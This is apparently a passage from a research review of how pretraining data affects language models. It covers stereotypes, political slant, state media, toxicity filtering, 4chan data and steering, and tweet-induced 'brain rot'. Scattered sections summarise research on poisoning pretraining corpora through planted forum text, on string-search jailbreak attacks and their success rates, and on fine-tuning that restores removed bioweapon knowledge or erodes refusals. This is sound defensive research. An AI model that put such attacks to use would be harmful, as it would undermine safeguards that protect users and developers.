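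None of these models was trained on social media alone, but Hanif and colleagues also tested two existing Indonesian models, IndoBERT and IndoBERTweet, the second of which was made for Twitter. On the Indonesian sentences, the Twitter model had the lower score in four of five subject areas, including religion and ideology (55.1 against 59.2 per cent) and ethnicity, gender and generation (61.3 against 67.7). Over all 544 pairs, the totals were about 310 stereotypes for the Twitter model and 317 for IndoBERT, practically a tie. On the same sentences in Javanese, Sundanese and Makasar, the Twitter model scored higher in nine of the fifteen combinations of language and subject, lower in four and the same in two. If Twitter text were far more stereotyped than other Indonesian text, the difference would probably be clearer, though the two models may also differ in other ways.

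The team also replaced a fifth of the Indonesian text with equal amounts of Javanese and Sundanese. This raised the score in almost every language tested, with both Wikipedia text and web crawl. The exception was a mix with two-fifths local-language text, which scored lower on the Indonesian sentences.

Part of the explanation may be that a model needs to know a language before it can reproduce its stereotypes. A model that has seen no Javanese can only guess between two Javanese sentences, which gives a score near 0.5. Other models in the study fit this account. Sailor2-8B, which was built from Qwen2.5-7B and adapted to Southeast Asian languages, scored about 6 points higher on average than the original. But better knowledge of Javanese cannot be the whole explanation, because adding local Wikipedia text also raised the score on Indonesian sentences. In a low-resource language, a score near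 0.5 may mean that the model is fair or that it barely understands the sentences. Testing how well the model knows the language would help distinguish the two.

### Political slant in large English corpora

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines political slant in random samples from four English pretraining corpora. Two language models together classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral (which includes documents with no political content). On average, only 5.4 per cent of documents were classed as left- or right-leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all four corpora, by between 1.66 and 2.55 to 1.

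The classifier found 75 per cent of right-leaning articles in a test set of American news but only 59 per cent of left-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger. As a second check, the team took the documents from 94 popular American news sites that the classifier had marked as political and counted them by each site's usual leaning. The imbalance was in the same direction in all three corpora that record web addresses. This is weaker support than it seems, because 74 of the 94 sites lean left. If each site had contributed the same number of articles, those from left-leaning sites would have outnumbered the rest by almost four to one.

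Ceron and colleagues also compared what the documents and the models trained on them say about eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. For the corpora they calculated

(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents),

so 300 documents for a policy and 100 against it give 0.5. For the models they used statements from European voting-advice websites, rephrased them in several ways and asked for each answer many times. The positions of models and corpora were strongly correlated, at 0.88 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match.

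The correlation doesn't show that the documents caused the models' opinions, as the team acknowledges. It also can't show that a model resembles its own corpus more than another model's, because the corpora are so similar. Their positions on the eight issues correlate at 0.96 on average, although their developers cleaned them in different ways. On some issues, such as foreign and economic policy, the corpora lean in the same direction but to different degrees.

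Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in both heavily and lightly curated corpora, and this similarity matters more to the dispute over forums than the correlation with models. Ceron and colleagues do not break the counts down by type of page, so forums could lean further left than news, less far left, or to the right. Their counts therefore give developers no basis for expecting that removing forums would balance a left-leaning corpus. The imbalance was largest in two sets of post-training examples, where left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.28 to 1 and 4.46 to 1. These sets are much smaller than a web crawl and developers assemble them deliberately, so selection by a developer does not guarantee balance either.

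Ceron and colleagues don't recommend aiming for an equal number of documents on each side, partly because giving every position equal room would include positions such as the defence of Nazism. All their documents are in English, and they instructed the classifier to define left and right by the Democratic and Republican parties, a definition that would make little sense for a corpus in Amharic or Khmer.

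### Partisan posts and partisan news

An experiment can separate the effect of a platform from the effect of partisan writing. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) took RoBERTa, an existing language model, and further trained a separate copy on each of six corpora: left-wing, centrist and right-wing text from Reddit, and the same three from news media. They then measured each copy's political leaning. Because all the copies started from the same model, differences between them had to come from the added text or from chance in training.

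The models picked up political leanings from their training text. Most also moved further from the centre when trained on text from after Donald Trump's rise in American politics than when trained on earlier text. The researchers take this as a sign that models can pick up growing polarisation from news as well as from social media.

Feng and colleagues then tested the original model and the left-wing and right-wing copies on detecting hate speech and misinformation. They compared the results by category as well as overall, because a detector that is strict with one side and lenient with the other may still have a normal average. The political leanings carried over into both tasks. Slant therefore matters even to developers who never intend their model to discuss politics, because a moderation tool built on it may treat groups or news outlets unequally.

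The experiment supports the first premise of the case for exclusion, that models reproduce what they are trained on. It gives much less support to the second. Partisan news could slant a model as partisan Reddit posts did, so the slant came from the selection of text and not from Reddit as such. Each copy of the model was also trained on text concentrated on one side. Reddit as a whole has subreddits for the left and the right, so a developer who takes all of them gets a mixture, which may be more or less balanced than the available newspapers, depending on who uses the platform.

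Anyone can write in a forum, a weakness that newspapers mostly lack. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that attackers can use public discussion sections on ordinary websites to plant text in pretraining corpora.

### State-controlled news

Governments can get their views into a corpus more simply, by publishing their own news. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb and FineWeb2 for pages from state media and found 118 million articles in 114 languages. Their definition of state media includes public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, as well as outlets under government control, such as Russia's RT. They took the classification from a database called State Media Monitor.

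State media make up only about 0.2 to 0.6 per cent of the corpus's English pages, but controlled outlets' share of those pages grew from 39 per cent in the 2013 crawls to 93 per cent in 2025. These figures apply the 2025 classification to every year, and it newly counts the American agency behind Voice of America as controlled. Under the 2022 classification, the share rose from 33 to 82 per cent. The steep rise from late 2024 happened mainly because independent outlets closed their sites to crawlers while controlled outlets mostly stayed open. A developer who respects those opt-outs, as copyright law may require, therefore gets a more slanted selection of state media without making any political decision.

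State media make up a much larger part of the text in some low-resource languages. The last column below multiplies the first two.

| Language | State media's share of pages | Share of these from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
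| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Amharic | 6.5% | 43.7% | 2.8% |
| Pashto | 5.9% | 31.2% | 1.8% |

The figures for Hausa and Māori show that a large share of state media need not mean a large share of government propaganda. Government-controlled outlets also publish non-political articles, such as reports on football and the weather. On contested subjects, though, careful editing can make the slant more consistent. Li and colleagues compared Russian and Ukrainian state media and found that they took opposite positions on Crimea.

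There is also evidence that such text affects models. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found that models write more favourably about governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This is a correlation, and it could also arise because people in those countries write more cautiously or more favourably about their governments elsewhere online. Two further results make an effect of state media more plausible. When Waight and colleagues put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English, the Chinese answers were more positive about China's leaders and institutions. They also continued pretraining a model on Chinese state-coordinated media, and it became more favourable towards the Chinese government, according to Li and colleagues' summary of the result.

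Removing forum text increases the share of every source that remains. Suppose that forums supplied a fifth of the Uyghur pages in a corpus and that none of those pages came from state media. Without them, the share of state media would rise from 17.8 to 22.3 per cent, and that of controlled outlets from 10.4 to 13 per cent. The forum pages might be rude, and some hateful, but they could also include some of the few Uyghur texts that no government had commissioned or approved. A developer who excludes them to reduce political bias would first have to check which way the rest of the corpus leans.

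## Does removing toxic text make a model less toxic?

The case for excluding social-media and forum text starts from the premise that models reproduce the kinds of text they are trained on. Researchers can test this by training copies of the same model on corpora with different amounts of toxic text. Most of these experiments measure base models, which have only been pretrained. Developers then train the chatbots people use to follow instructions and avoid abusive language, a stage called post-training, so a corpus that makes a base model more toxic does not necessarily have the same effect on the finished chatbot.

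The usual test is RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that Gehman and colleagues collected from web pages. The model continues each opening 25 times, and a classifier scores each continuation for toxicity. The result is the share of openings with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more, so even rare toxic continuations can raise it sharply. If each continuation has a 2 per cent chance of reaching that score, the result is about 40 per cent.

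### Five filters on the same corpus

Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 English models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They varied the corpus's age, sources, quality filter and toxicity filter, one at a time. To filter for toxicity, they took a version of C4 without its usual blocklist, scored every document with Perspective API and removed those that scored above a threshold. They also built a reverse filter that removed the documents with the lowest scores.

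The researchers tested toxic output on the base models directly. They fine-tuned the models before testing how well they could recognise toxicity in labelled examples, which a model must do to help moderate a platform, and how well they could answer questions from 27 datasets unrelated to toxicity.

| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Harmless openings with a toxic continuation | Toxic openings with a toxic continuation | Change in recognising toxicity | Change in question answering |
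|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 84.6% | – | – |
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | 41.9% | 84.3% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | 40.3% | 81.1% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | 34.8% | 71.3% | −1.6% | −1.3% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | 30.0% | 65.2% | −1.8% | −2.1% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | 19.8% | 55.0% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Score below 0.06 | 92% | 49.6% | 87.8% | +1.4% | +1.6% |

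Removing the most toxic 2 per cent of the corpus had almost no effect on how much toxic text the model produced. Toxic output fell clearly only when the filter also removed documents whose toxicity scores were uncertain. Even with the strictest filter, the model produced toxic text for one in five harmless prompts.

Filtering made models only slightly worse at recognising toxicity until the strictest filter, where most of the loss came from DynaHate, a dataset of hateful and harmless sentences that people wrote to fool a classifier. The score on DynaHate's last round fell from 84.2 to 75.6, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The score on Toxigen, a dataset of subtle slights against minorities, fell by less than a point. Fine-tuning on labelled examples evidently didn't make up for everything the model had missed in pretraining.

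Longpre and colleagues tested a toxicity filter that keeps 76 per cent of the corpus, and they give the resulting loss in question answering as 2.7 per cent in their summary and 2.1 per cent in their full results. The smaller figure is probably right, because the full results list 2.7 per cent for the strictest filter. Having less training text, which they suggest as a possible cause, can hardly explain the whole loss. They list a single training length for their large models, which works out at about 185 billion tokens. The filtered corpus still had 171 billion, so the model had to reread only about a twelfth of it. A quality filter that removed slightly more text raised question-answering scores by over 1 per cent, so the toxicity filter probably removed some useful documents.

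### The Pile without its "social" sources

The same team also removed whole sources from the Pile, an English corpus whose 22 sources they sorted into nine groups. One group, labelled "social", makes up about 1 per cent of the tokens. Removing it raised the average question-answering score by 0.3 per cent. Scores fell by 3.7 per cent on web questions and 3.5 per cent on common-sense questions, but rose by 3.5 per cent on academic questions. Toxic output barely changed (+0.4 per cent).

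The group's label is misleading, so this is a less direct test of source exclusion than it appears. The group contains film and video subtitles, proceedings of the European Parliament, emails from the energy company Enron, chat logs of users of the Ubuntu operating system, and posts from Hacker News, a technology forum. It has no Reddit, Twitter or Facebook posts. Removing either of two other groups made more difference to toxic output, which fell by 6.2 per cent without books and by 5.2 per cent without the web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

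The losses on web and common-sense questions may not mean much either. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained on the same text will differ somewhat, and Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once. Each of the nine removals lowered scores by at least 2.5 per cent on web questions and at least 1.1 per cent on common-sense questions. Removing court filings and patents lowered them by 2.9 and 2.6 per cent, though patents seem unlikely to teach common sense. It is more likely that the one model trained on the full Pile happened to do well on these questions, so all the others look worse by comparison.

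Single runs can still support a conclusion when many of them show the same trend. Toxic output fell at almost every step across five thresholds on C4, and mostly did so on the Pile, which would rarely happen by chance. Smaller differences are less reliable. Longpre and colleagues also report that quality filters raise toxic output by 7 to 11 per cent, but removing the best documents instead also raised it by 10 per cent. Part of the rise depends on which baseline figure is used. On prompts about gender, race and religion, they give the toxic share for unfiltered C4 as 3.9 per cent in one set of results and 3.4 per cent in another. With the higher figure, the 11 per cent rise shrinks to about 6 per cent.

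### Human ratings of filtered models

Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to choose which documents to remove and to grade the output. A model could therefore score well by avoiding words that Perspective rates as toxic, without becoming any less toxic. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, had already checked this with human raters at the AI company DeepMind. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 and on three filtered versions that kept 85, 57 and 22 per cent of the documents. The share of harmless prompts that led to a toxic continuation was 44 per cent with the full C4, and 28, 20 and 17 per cent with the filtered versions, respectively.

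At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations per setting. Their ratings broadly agreed with Perspective's, so the improvement was real. But after strong filtering, people did not judge most of the continuations that Perspective still scored as very toxic to be toxic. Among the most heavily filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2 per cent contained the word "gay". A developer who kept tightening the filter to lower the remaining scores could end up training the model not to mention gay people.

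The strictest filter also made the model worse at predicting text, to about the level of an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Its predictions worsened more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in white-aligned English. Welbl and colleagues got a better result by filtering the model's output instead of its training data. They generated up to four continuations from the unfiltered model and used a separate classifier to pick a harmless one, which reduced the 44 per cent to 5 per cent.

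Filtering does not have to shrink the corpus. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) replaced the toxic documents in a billion-token sample of OpenWebText with clean ones. For a billion-parameter model, the share of prompts that led to a toxic continuation fell from 59.1 to 35.7 per cent. The model predicted ordinary web text as well as before, but scored 1.8 points lower on a test of predicting a passage's last word. Filtering by a list of banned words reduced the toxic share only to 44.8 per cent. These are best-case figures, since the classifier that filtered the text also scored the output.

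Two other approaches also lowered measured toxicity. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) describes using a language model's own predictions to find harmful text, and reports lower maximum toxicity in models trained on the remaining text. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), models trained on rewritten text used toxic words much less often. They also gave shorter answers to toxic prompts, some of them empty, so part of the reduction may come from the models writing less.

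Removing toxic text from the corpus does make a base model's output less toxic, but the relation is loose. In the experiment on C4, filtering had to remove about a quarter of the corpus to lower the rate of toxic output on harmless prompts by about a quarter.

### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

Most developers train their base models further. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether toxic text in pretraining might make toxicity easier to remove afterwards. They trained one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They varied the 4chan share from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of 5 but kept the amount of clean text constant, so no model did worse for lack of it. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random starts.

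Their explanation begins with how a model stores what it knows. For every token, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations, which one can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. A feature of the text, such as toxicity, corresponds roughly to a direction in that space. A model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap of feature i by its entanglement,

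E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|,

where v_i is the direction of feature i, with length 1. The product of two such directions is the cosine of the angle between them, so entanglement is 0 for a feature at right angles to all others and 1 for a feature that shares its line with another.

Suppose a model has two dimensions for three features: toxicity, slang and football. If their directions are evenly spread, 120 degrees apart, every pair has a dot product of −0.5, and each feature has an entanglement of 0.5. Pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity then also shifts slang and football by half a unit each. Now suppose slang lies at 80 degrees from toxicity and football at 100, on the same side. Toxicity's entanglement drops to 0.17, and the same push shifts the other two by only 0.17 units each. But slang and football are now only 20 degrees apart, which raises their entanglement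 to 0.94.

Somebody always has to pay, since for N features in M dimensions the largest entanglement cannot be lower than

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M)),

which is 0.5 in this example. Li and colleagues suspected that a feature the model rarely meets ends up with a crowded direction. They tested this on a toy model with four dimensions and twelve features, training it ten times on each mixture of data. When they gave the rare features more training data, the entanglement of those features fell towards that of the others.

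In the larger models, Li and colleagues did not measure entanglement directly but trained simple classifiers to tell toxic from harmless text using the activations of each attention head, one of the 384 small units in which the model relates tokens to one another. When 4chan made up 25 per cent of the training data, these classifiers were on average about one percentage point more accurate than with no 4chan data. The average gain was small, but more heads had very high accuracy, which matters because the steering method used in the study acts only on the best 30. It shifts the activations of those heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes.

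The next table compares the clean model with the one whose corpus was 10 per cent 4chan, on prompts from Toxigen and RealToxicityPrompts. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is less toxic. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common post-training method that trains a model on pairs of answers in which the one people preferred is marked.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxigen: clean | Toxigen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan |
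|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model. After every treatment it was less toxic than the clean model, slightly with ordinary fine-tuning and by a lot with steering or DPO. Li and colleagues attribute both results to the many examples of abuse in the training data. These examples make the model more likely to produce abuse, but they also give toxicity a clearer direction in its internal representations, which a developer can then suppress. The advantage increased until 4chan text made up about 10 per cent of the training data. Beyond that, toxicity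 under steering rose again but stayed below that of the clean model.

Strong steering made the 4chan model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text, which the toxicity scores don't measure. It harmed the clean model's predictions less. Weak steering allows a fairer comparison. The weakly steered 4chan model predicted text better than the clean model did under medium steering, and it was less toxic on both sets of prompts.

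The experiment has no control with ordinary forum text. 4chan posts contain slang, argument and short replies as well as abuse, so a polite forum might have provided some of the same benefit. The amounts tested are also unlike those in real corpora. If a forum makes up a tenth of a corpus and 4 per cent of its posts are abusive, it adds 0.4 per cent abusive text. The smallest amount above zero that Li and colleagues tested was 5 per cent, so the effect of amounts in between is unknown. They did not test larger models, other languages or reinforcement learning, another kind of post-training in which a model learns from scores for its own answers.

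One test used attacks that search for a string of characters to make a model comply with harmful requests. Under strong steering, these attacks succeeded on 46 per cent of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5 per cent for the 4chan model. The difference of 15 requests could be due to chance.

### Removing toxic sentences from a small corpus

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, seem to have found the opposite, that bad data leads to worse models. They used BabyLMs, small BERT-like models trained on about 100 million words of transcribed speech, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. Training one took about 30 hours of processor time instead of more than 500, so they could run experiments that few researchers attempt on bigger models.

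Classifiers flagged 3.39 per cent of the corpus's sentences as toxic or hateful. Trhlik and colleagues trained one model with those sentences removed and another with an equal number of harmless sentences removed instead. They measured bias by how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its counterpart, as Hanif and colleagues did for Indonesian. Both models lost a little language ability, but only the one trained without the flagged sentences became markedly less biased.

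The second model matters because weaker models tend to look less biased, as the Indonesian results suggested. Across nine BabyLMs, language ability and bias had a correlation of 0.83, so any change that damaged a model could have made it look fairer. Here both removals did the same damage, but only one reduced bias that much.

In a third version, the language model Llama 3.3 rewrote the toxic sentences politely, and the team dropped the few it could not rewrite. Rewriting slightly improved language ability but reduced bias much less than deletion did. Trhlik and colleagues suspect that Llama's own style and biases entered the corpus with the new sentences. Stereotypes may also have survived the rewriting, since it was meant to preserve meaning.

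The results of the two experiments are compatible. Li and colleagues' models also behaved worse when their training data included toxic text, until the researchers steered them or trained them further. Trhlik and colleagues did neither after removing the sentences. Trhlik and colleagues also measured stereotypes, which the toxicity scores in Li and colleagues' experiment mostly miss. Nobody has measured stereotyping in the steered 4chan models.

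For forum text, the BabyLM result supports filtering over exclusion, because it came from deleting individual sentences and keeping the other 96.61 per cent of the corpus. It still needs confirmation. Trhlik and colleagues report repeated runs for a different method but not for this one, and they say that BabyLM findings must be confirmed with larger models.

### Filtering out knowledge and filtering out tendencies

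Filtering has worked far better at removing certain kinds of knowledge than at reducing toxicity. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The model did much worse on questions about the subject and no worse on unrelated tests. It also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as models with the best post-training safeguards could withstand.

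In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) similarly filtered medical content from training data. Removing individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, with less damage to other abilities. Filtering also had a greater effect on larger models. In the largest, it slowed learning so much that reaching the same level of medical ability would take 7,000 times as much computing.

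O'Brien and colleagues propose that toxicity is different because it is a tendency that doesn't depend on particular facts. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that never sees those documents can't learn it elsewhere. But a model can learn contempt from novels, court reports and quoted arguments, and form insults from ordinary words. They also suggest that a model may even need to have learned what toxic behaviour looks like to avoid it reliably.

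They offer this as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet compared the results of filtering both kinds of text from the same corpus with equal care. Some tendencies also depend partly on knowledge. For example, a model is unlikely to produce a rare slur if it was never trained on the word. Filtering can change tendencies too, since it made Longpre and colleagues' base models steadily less toxic. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible as a claim about which effects of filtering last once people fine-tune a model or try to provoke it.

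The distinction suggests that filtering out toxic text may remove the knowledge a model needs to recognise abuse without removing its ability to produce it. Recognising a disguised insult takes the kind of knowledge that Longpre and colleagues' most heavily filtered model lacked when tested on DynaHate. Yet the same model still gave at least one toxic continuation to 55 per cent of the toxic openings.

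Filtering training data does not control what users put in the prompt. A model trained without dangerous biology can still use it if someone pastes it in, and a model trained on polite text can pick up the tone of an abusive message.

### After post-training

The benefit of filtering tends to shrink once developers train a model further. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports this for a different kind of unwanted text, discussions of AI systems, which could teach a model to expect AI to misbehave. The researchers added many artificial examples of well-behaved AI to the corpus. Filtering out the existing discussions then improved base models only slightly more, and the gain was even smaller after post-training. They judged it too small to justify the complexity of filtering and the risk of losing useful text.

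In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report more favourable results from changing the training data. Their method cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent. The reduction can't be credited to filtering alone, because the method also included rewriting harmful web pages, adding dialogues in which a model refuses harmful requests, and tagging unsafe text so that the model could avoid producing it. When O'Brien and colleagues tested Maini and colleagues' models, the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

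Keeping toxic text in the corpus may even be more useful than removing it, if the developer marks it as something to avoid. Coalson and colleagues located the tokens that contributed most to toxic output and, instead of deleting them, trained the model to assign them low probability. This reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation to 6.5 per cent, compared with 35.7 per cent for their filter. Doing this during pretraining made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Applying the same method to a finished base model reduced toxicity about as much, with almost none of that damage.

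A developer who plans thorough post-training therefore has little reason to remove toxic text from a corpus and, if Li and colleagues' result holds for larger models, some reason to keep a little. But some post-training is less effective. In Coalson and colleagues' comparison, a model trained on unfiltered text and then with DPO produced toxic continuations for 43.3 per cent of openings, more than a model trained on filtered text. DPO did slightly better than filtering on harmless openings (17.4 per cent against 20.1) but much worse on toxic ones (69.2 against 51.3).

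The choice is harder for developers working in small languages. They often release base models and may have no preference data for further training, although post-training in English partly carries over to other languages. Toxic text in the corpus would therefore affect their users more. Removing it would probably also reduce the model's abilities more, because the experiments in which filtering lowered question-answering performance by only 2 or 3 per cent started from English corpora of well over 100 billion tokens, and small languages have far less text.

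## Does it matter at which stage of training the text is used?

Most filtering experiments so far have trained models from scratch, so each forum post was one text among a great many. Developers can also add posts later, during continued pretraining or fine-tuning. Continued pretraining trains an existing model further to predict the next token, usually on a much smaller body of new text. Fine-tuning may use only a thousand examples of the answers developers want. Two recent studies that tested low-quality text at different stages seem to disagree about how much harm it does.

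### Continued pretraining on tweets

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, continued the pretraining of four finished models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on English posts from Twitter, now X. They defined junk in two ways. The first definition was based on engagement. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no reactions. The second was based on content. The language model GPT-4o-mini separated junk, such as clickbait, conspiracy theories and boasting about holidays, from high-quality posts. Its labels matched those of three human annotators 76 per cent of the time.

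Each set contained 1.22 million tokens, and training made three passes through it. The team then fine-tuned every model on 5,000 instructions with answers, because training on raw text weakens a model's ability to follow instructions. The table gives the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, including two extra controls (random tweets and the web corpus C4). "Long texts" tests how well a model finds and combines information in about 4,000 tokens of text.

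| Text used in continued pretraining | Science questions, reasoning step by step | Long texts | Compliance with harmful requests (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| C4 | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Long tweets without reactions | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
| High-quality tweets | 76.6 | 93.8 | 83.8 |
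| Junk tweets by content | 67.7 | 86.2 | 84.4 |

Short, popular tweets did the most damage on all three tests. Tweets classed as junk for their content also lowered reasoning and long-text scores, but their effect on safety was almost the same as that of the high-quality tweets, which raised compliance with harmful requests from 61.4 to 83.8. Further training on raw text seems to undo some of a chat model's training to refuse such requests, even when the text is harmless.

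Random tweets are the closest to what a developer would get from a platform dump. They harmed step-by-step reasoning no more than C4 did, so that loss may come from continued pretraining in general. They did much more harm than C4 on long texts, which is plausible after training on short posts, and somewhat more on safety.

The damage also varied with the model and the training settings. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, popular junk lowered the reasoning score by only 4.5 points compared with its control and raised compliance with harmful requests by about one point. The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, had a larger effect. At ten times the usual rate, even the long control tweets reduced Llama's long-text score to 40.3. At a tenth of the usual rate, the model trained entirely on junk still scored 87.6.

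Abusive content was probably not the main cause of the lower reasoning scores, because a toxicity classifier gave the popular tweets an average score of 0.052 and their controls 0.031, both very low. In most of its wrong answers, the model trained on popular tweets had skipped the reasoning. Popularity had an effect separate from length. Choosing tweets by popularity alone lowered the reasoning score by 16.6 points compared with unpopular ones, and choosing them by shortness alone lowered it by 10 points.

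This is awkward for developers who use votes as a sign of quality, as Soldaini and colleagues did for Reddit. But their threshold of three votes is far below 500 reactions, and their minimum length excluded the kind of short post that caused the harm here. Xing and colleagues also warn against applying their results to Reddit, where discussions are organised by topic and may contain longer arguments.

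They then tried to repair the Llama model trained on short, popular tweets. Fine-tuning it on 50,000 examples instead of 5,000 helped more than continued pretraining on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4. In the best repaired models, the gap with the original model fell from about 20 points to 17.3 on reasoning, from about 23 to 9 on long texts and from about 27 to 17.4 on harmful requests. Reasoning recovered very little, but the attempt was small, since continued pretraining often uses billions of tokens.

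### Training from scratch on unfiltered web text

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models from scratch to find which corpus gives the best result when compute is not a constraint. They drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions.

| What the filter keeps | Share left | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
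| Pages with common English words such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Pages without excessive repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| Pages that a classifier labels as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| Pages that pass all these filters and similar rules (RefinedWeb) | 13% | 87 million |
| The same, after deduplication and a quality filter (DCLM-Baseline) | 2.1% | 14 million |

Each model's score was its loss on three collections of English text. Loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a lower loss means better prediction. The best model's loss was 3.37, which corresponds to a typical probability of about one in 29.

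When little compute was used for training, the unfiltered sample produced the worst models. With enough passes over the text, models of 330 million parameters or more did better on it than on any of the filtered versions. A 15-million-parameter model trained on the unfiltered sample showed no sign of catching up with those trained on four of the five filtered versions. The strictest filter was at a disadvantage because it left only 14 million tokens, but large models still did better on unfiltered text when the team gave that filter 100 million tokens to work with.

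Mohri and colleagues also added deliberately bad text. They took more pages from Common Crawl, shuffled the words within each page, and mixed the pages into the sample. Models with 330 million parameters eventually predicted normal text better with these pages than without them, except with the largest addition, which was eight times the size of the sample. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris".

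A simplified mathematical model suggests why size matters. Suppose a corpus contains k separate kinds of pattern with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₖ, and the model has room for r of them. Its smallest possible error is then

noise + σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + σ²ₖ,

the sum of everything it has no room for. Let two useful patterns have strengths 3 and 1, and a junk pattern strength 2. A model with room for two patterns learns the useful one of strength 3 and the junk, and misses the other useful one. Filtering out the junk would fix this. A model with room for all three learns both useful patterns anyway, and the junk costs it nothing.

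The advantage of unfiltered text takes longer to appear in bigger corpora. For unfiltered text to beat RefinedWeb, a billion-parameter model needed roughly one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. For a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues project that this would take about 10³⁰ computing operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. A developer with trillions of tokens of English therefore still has good reason to filter.

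### Why the results can both be right

Before the experiment, developers had trained Xing and colleagues' models on trillions of tokens and taught them to reason in steps and refuse harmful requests. The tweets amounted to less than a thousandth of a per cent of that text, but they came at the end. In the runs that used only junk, every training step trained the model to predict short posts, with no other text to counteract the effect. An untrained model has no such abilities to forget, and a mixed corpus trains it on other kinds of text throughout.

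The share of junk mattered even in continued pretraining. When popular tweets made up 20 per cent of the new text and long tweets the rest, Llama scored almost the same as with long tweets alone. At 50 per cent, its long-text score fell from 89.7 to 80, and its compliance with harmful requests was as high as with popular tweets alone. In a full web corpus, short viral posts would usually be a small minority.

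The two teams also measured different things. Mohri and colleagues used prediction loss and a few simple English question sets, and did not measure toxicity. Their account of when a filter helps shows why low loss is no guarantee of polite output. If the unfiltered model gives the right next word probability P, a filter changes this to

P / (P + (1 − P) × w/c),

where c is the share of texts with the right word that the filter keeps, and w is the share of texts with a wrong word that it keeps. With P = 0.9, c = 0.8 and w = 0.4, the probability rises to about 0.95. A filter helps if it removes wrong texts more readily than right ones, but there is little to gain when most texts are already right. In a small check of Common Crawl on four school and university subjects, texts supporting the correct answer to an exam question were more than ten times as common as texts contradicting it.

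This works for the capital of France because the right answer is also the one a developer wants. After an insulting opening, the right prediction may be another insult, so a lower loss can come with more abuse. The loss figures therefore don't contradict Longpre and colleagues' finding that base models became less toxic with more filtering. Mohri and colleagues also did no post-training, so their results can't show whether unfiltered text would do lasting harm to a chatbot.

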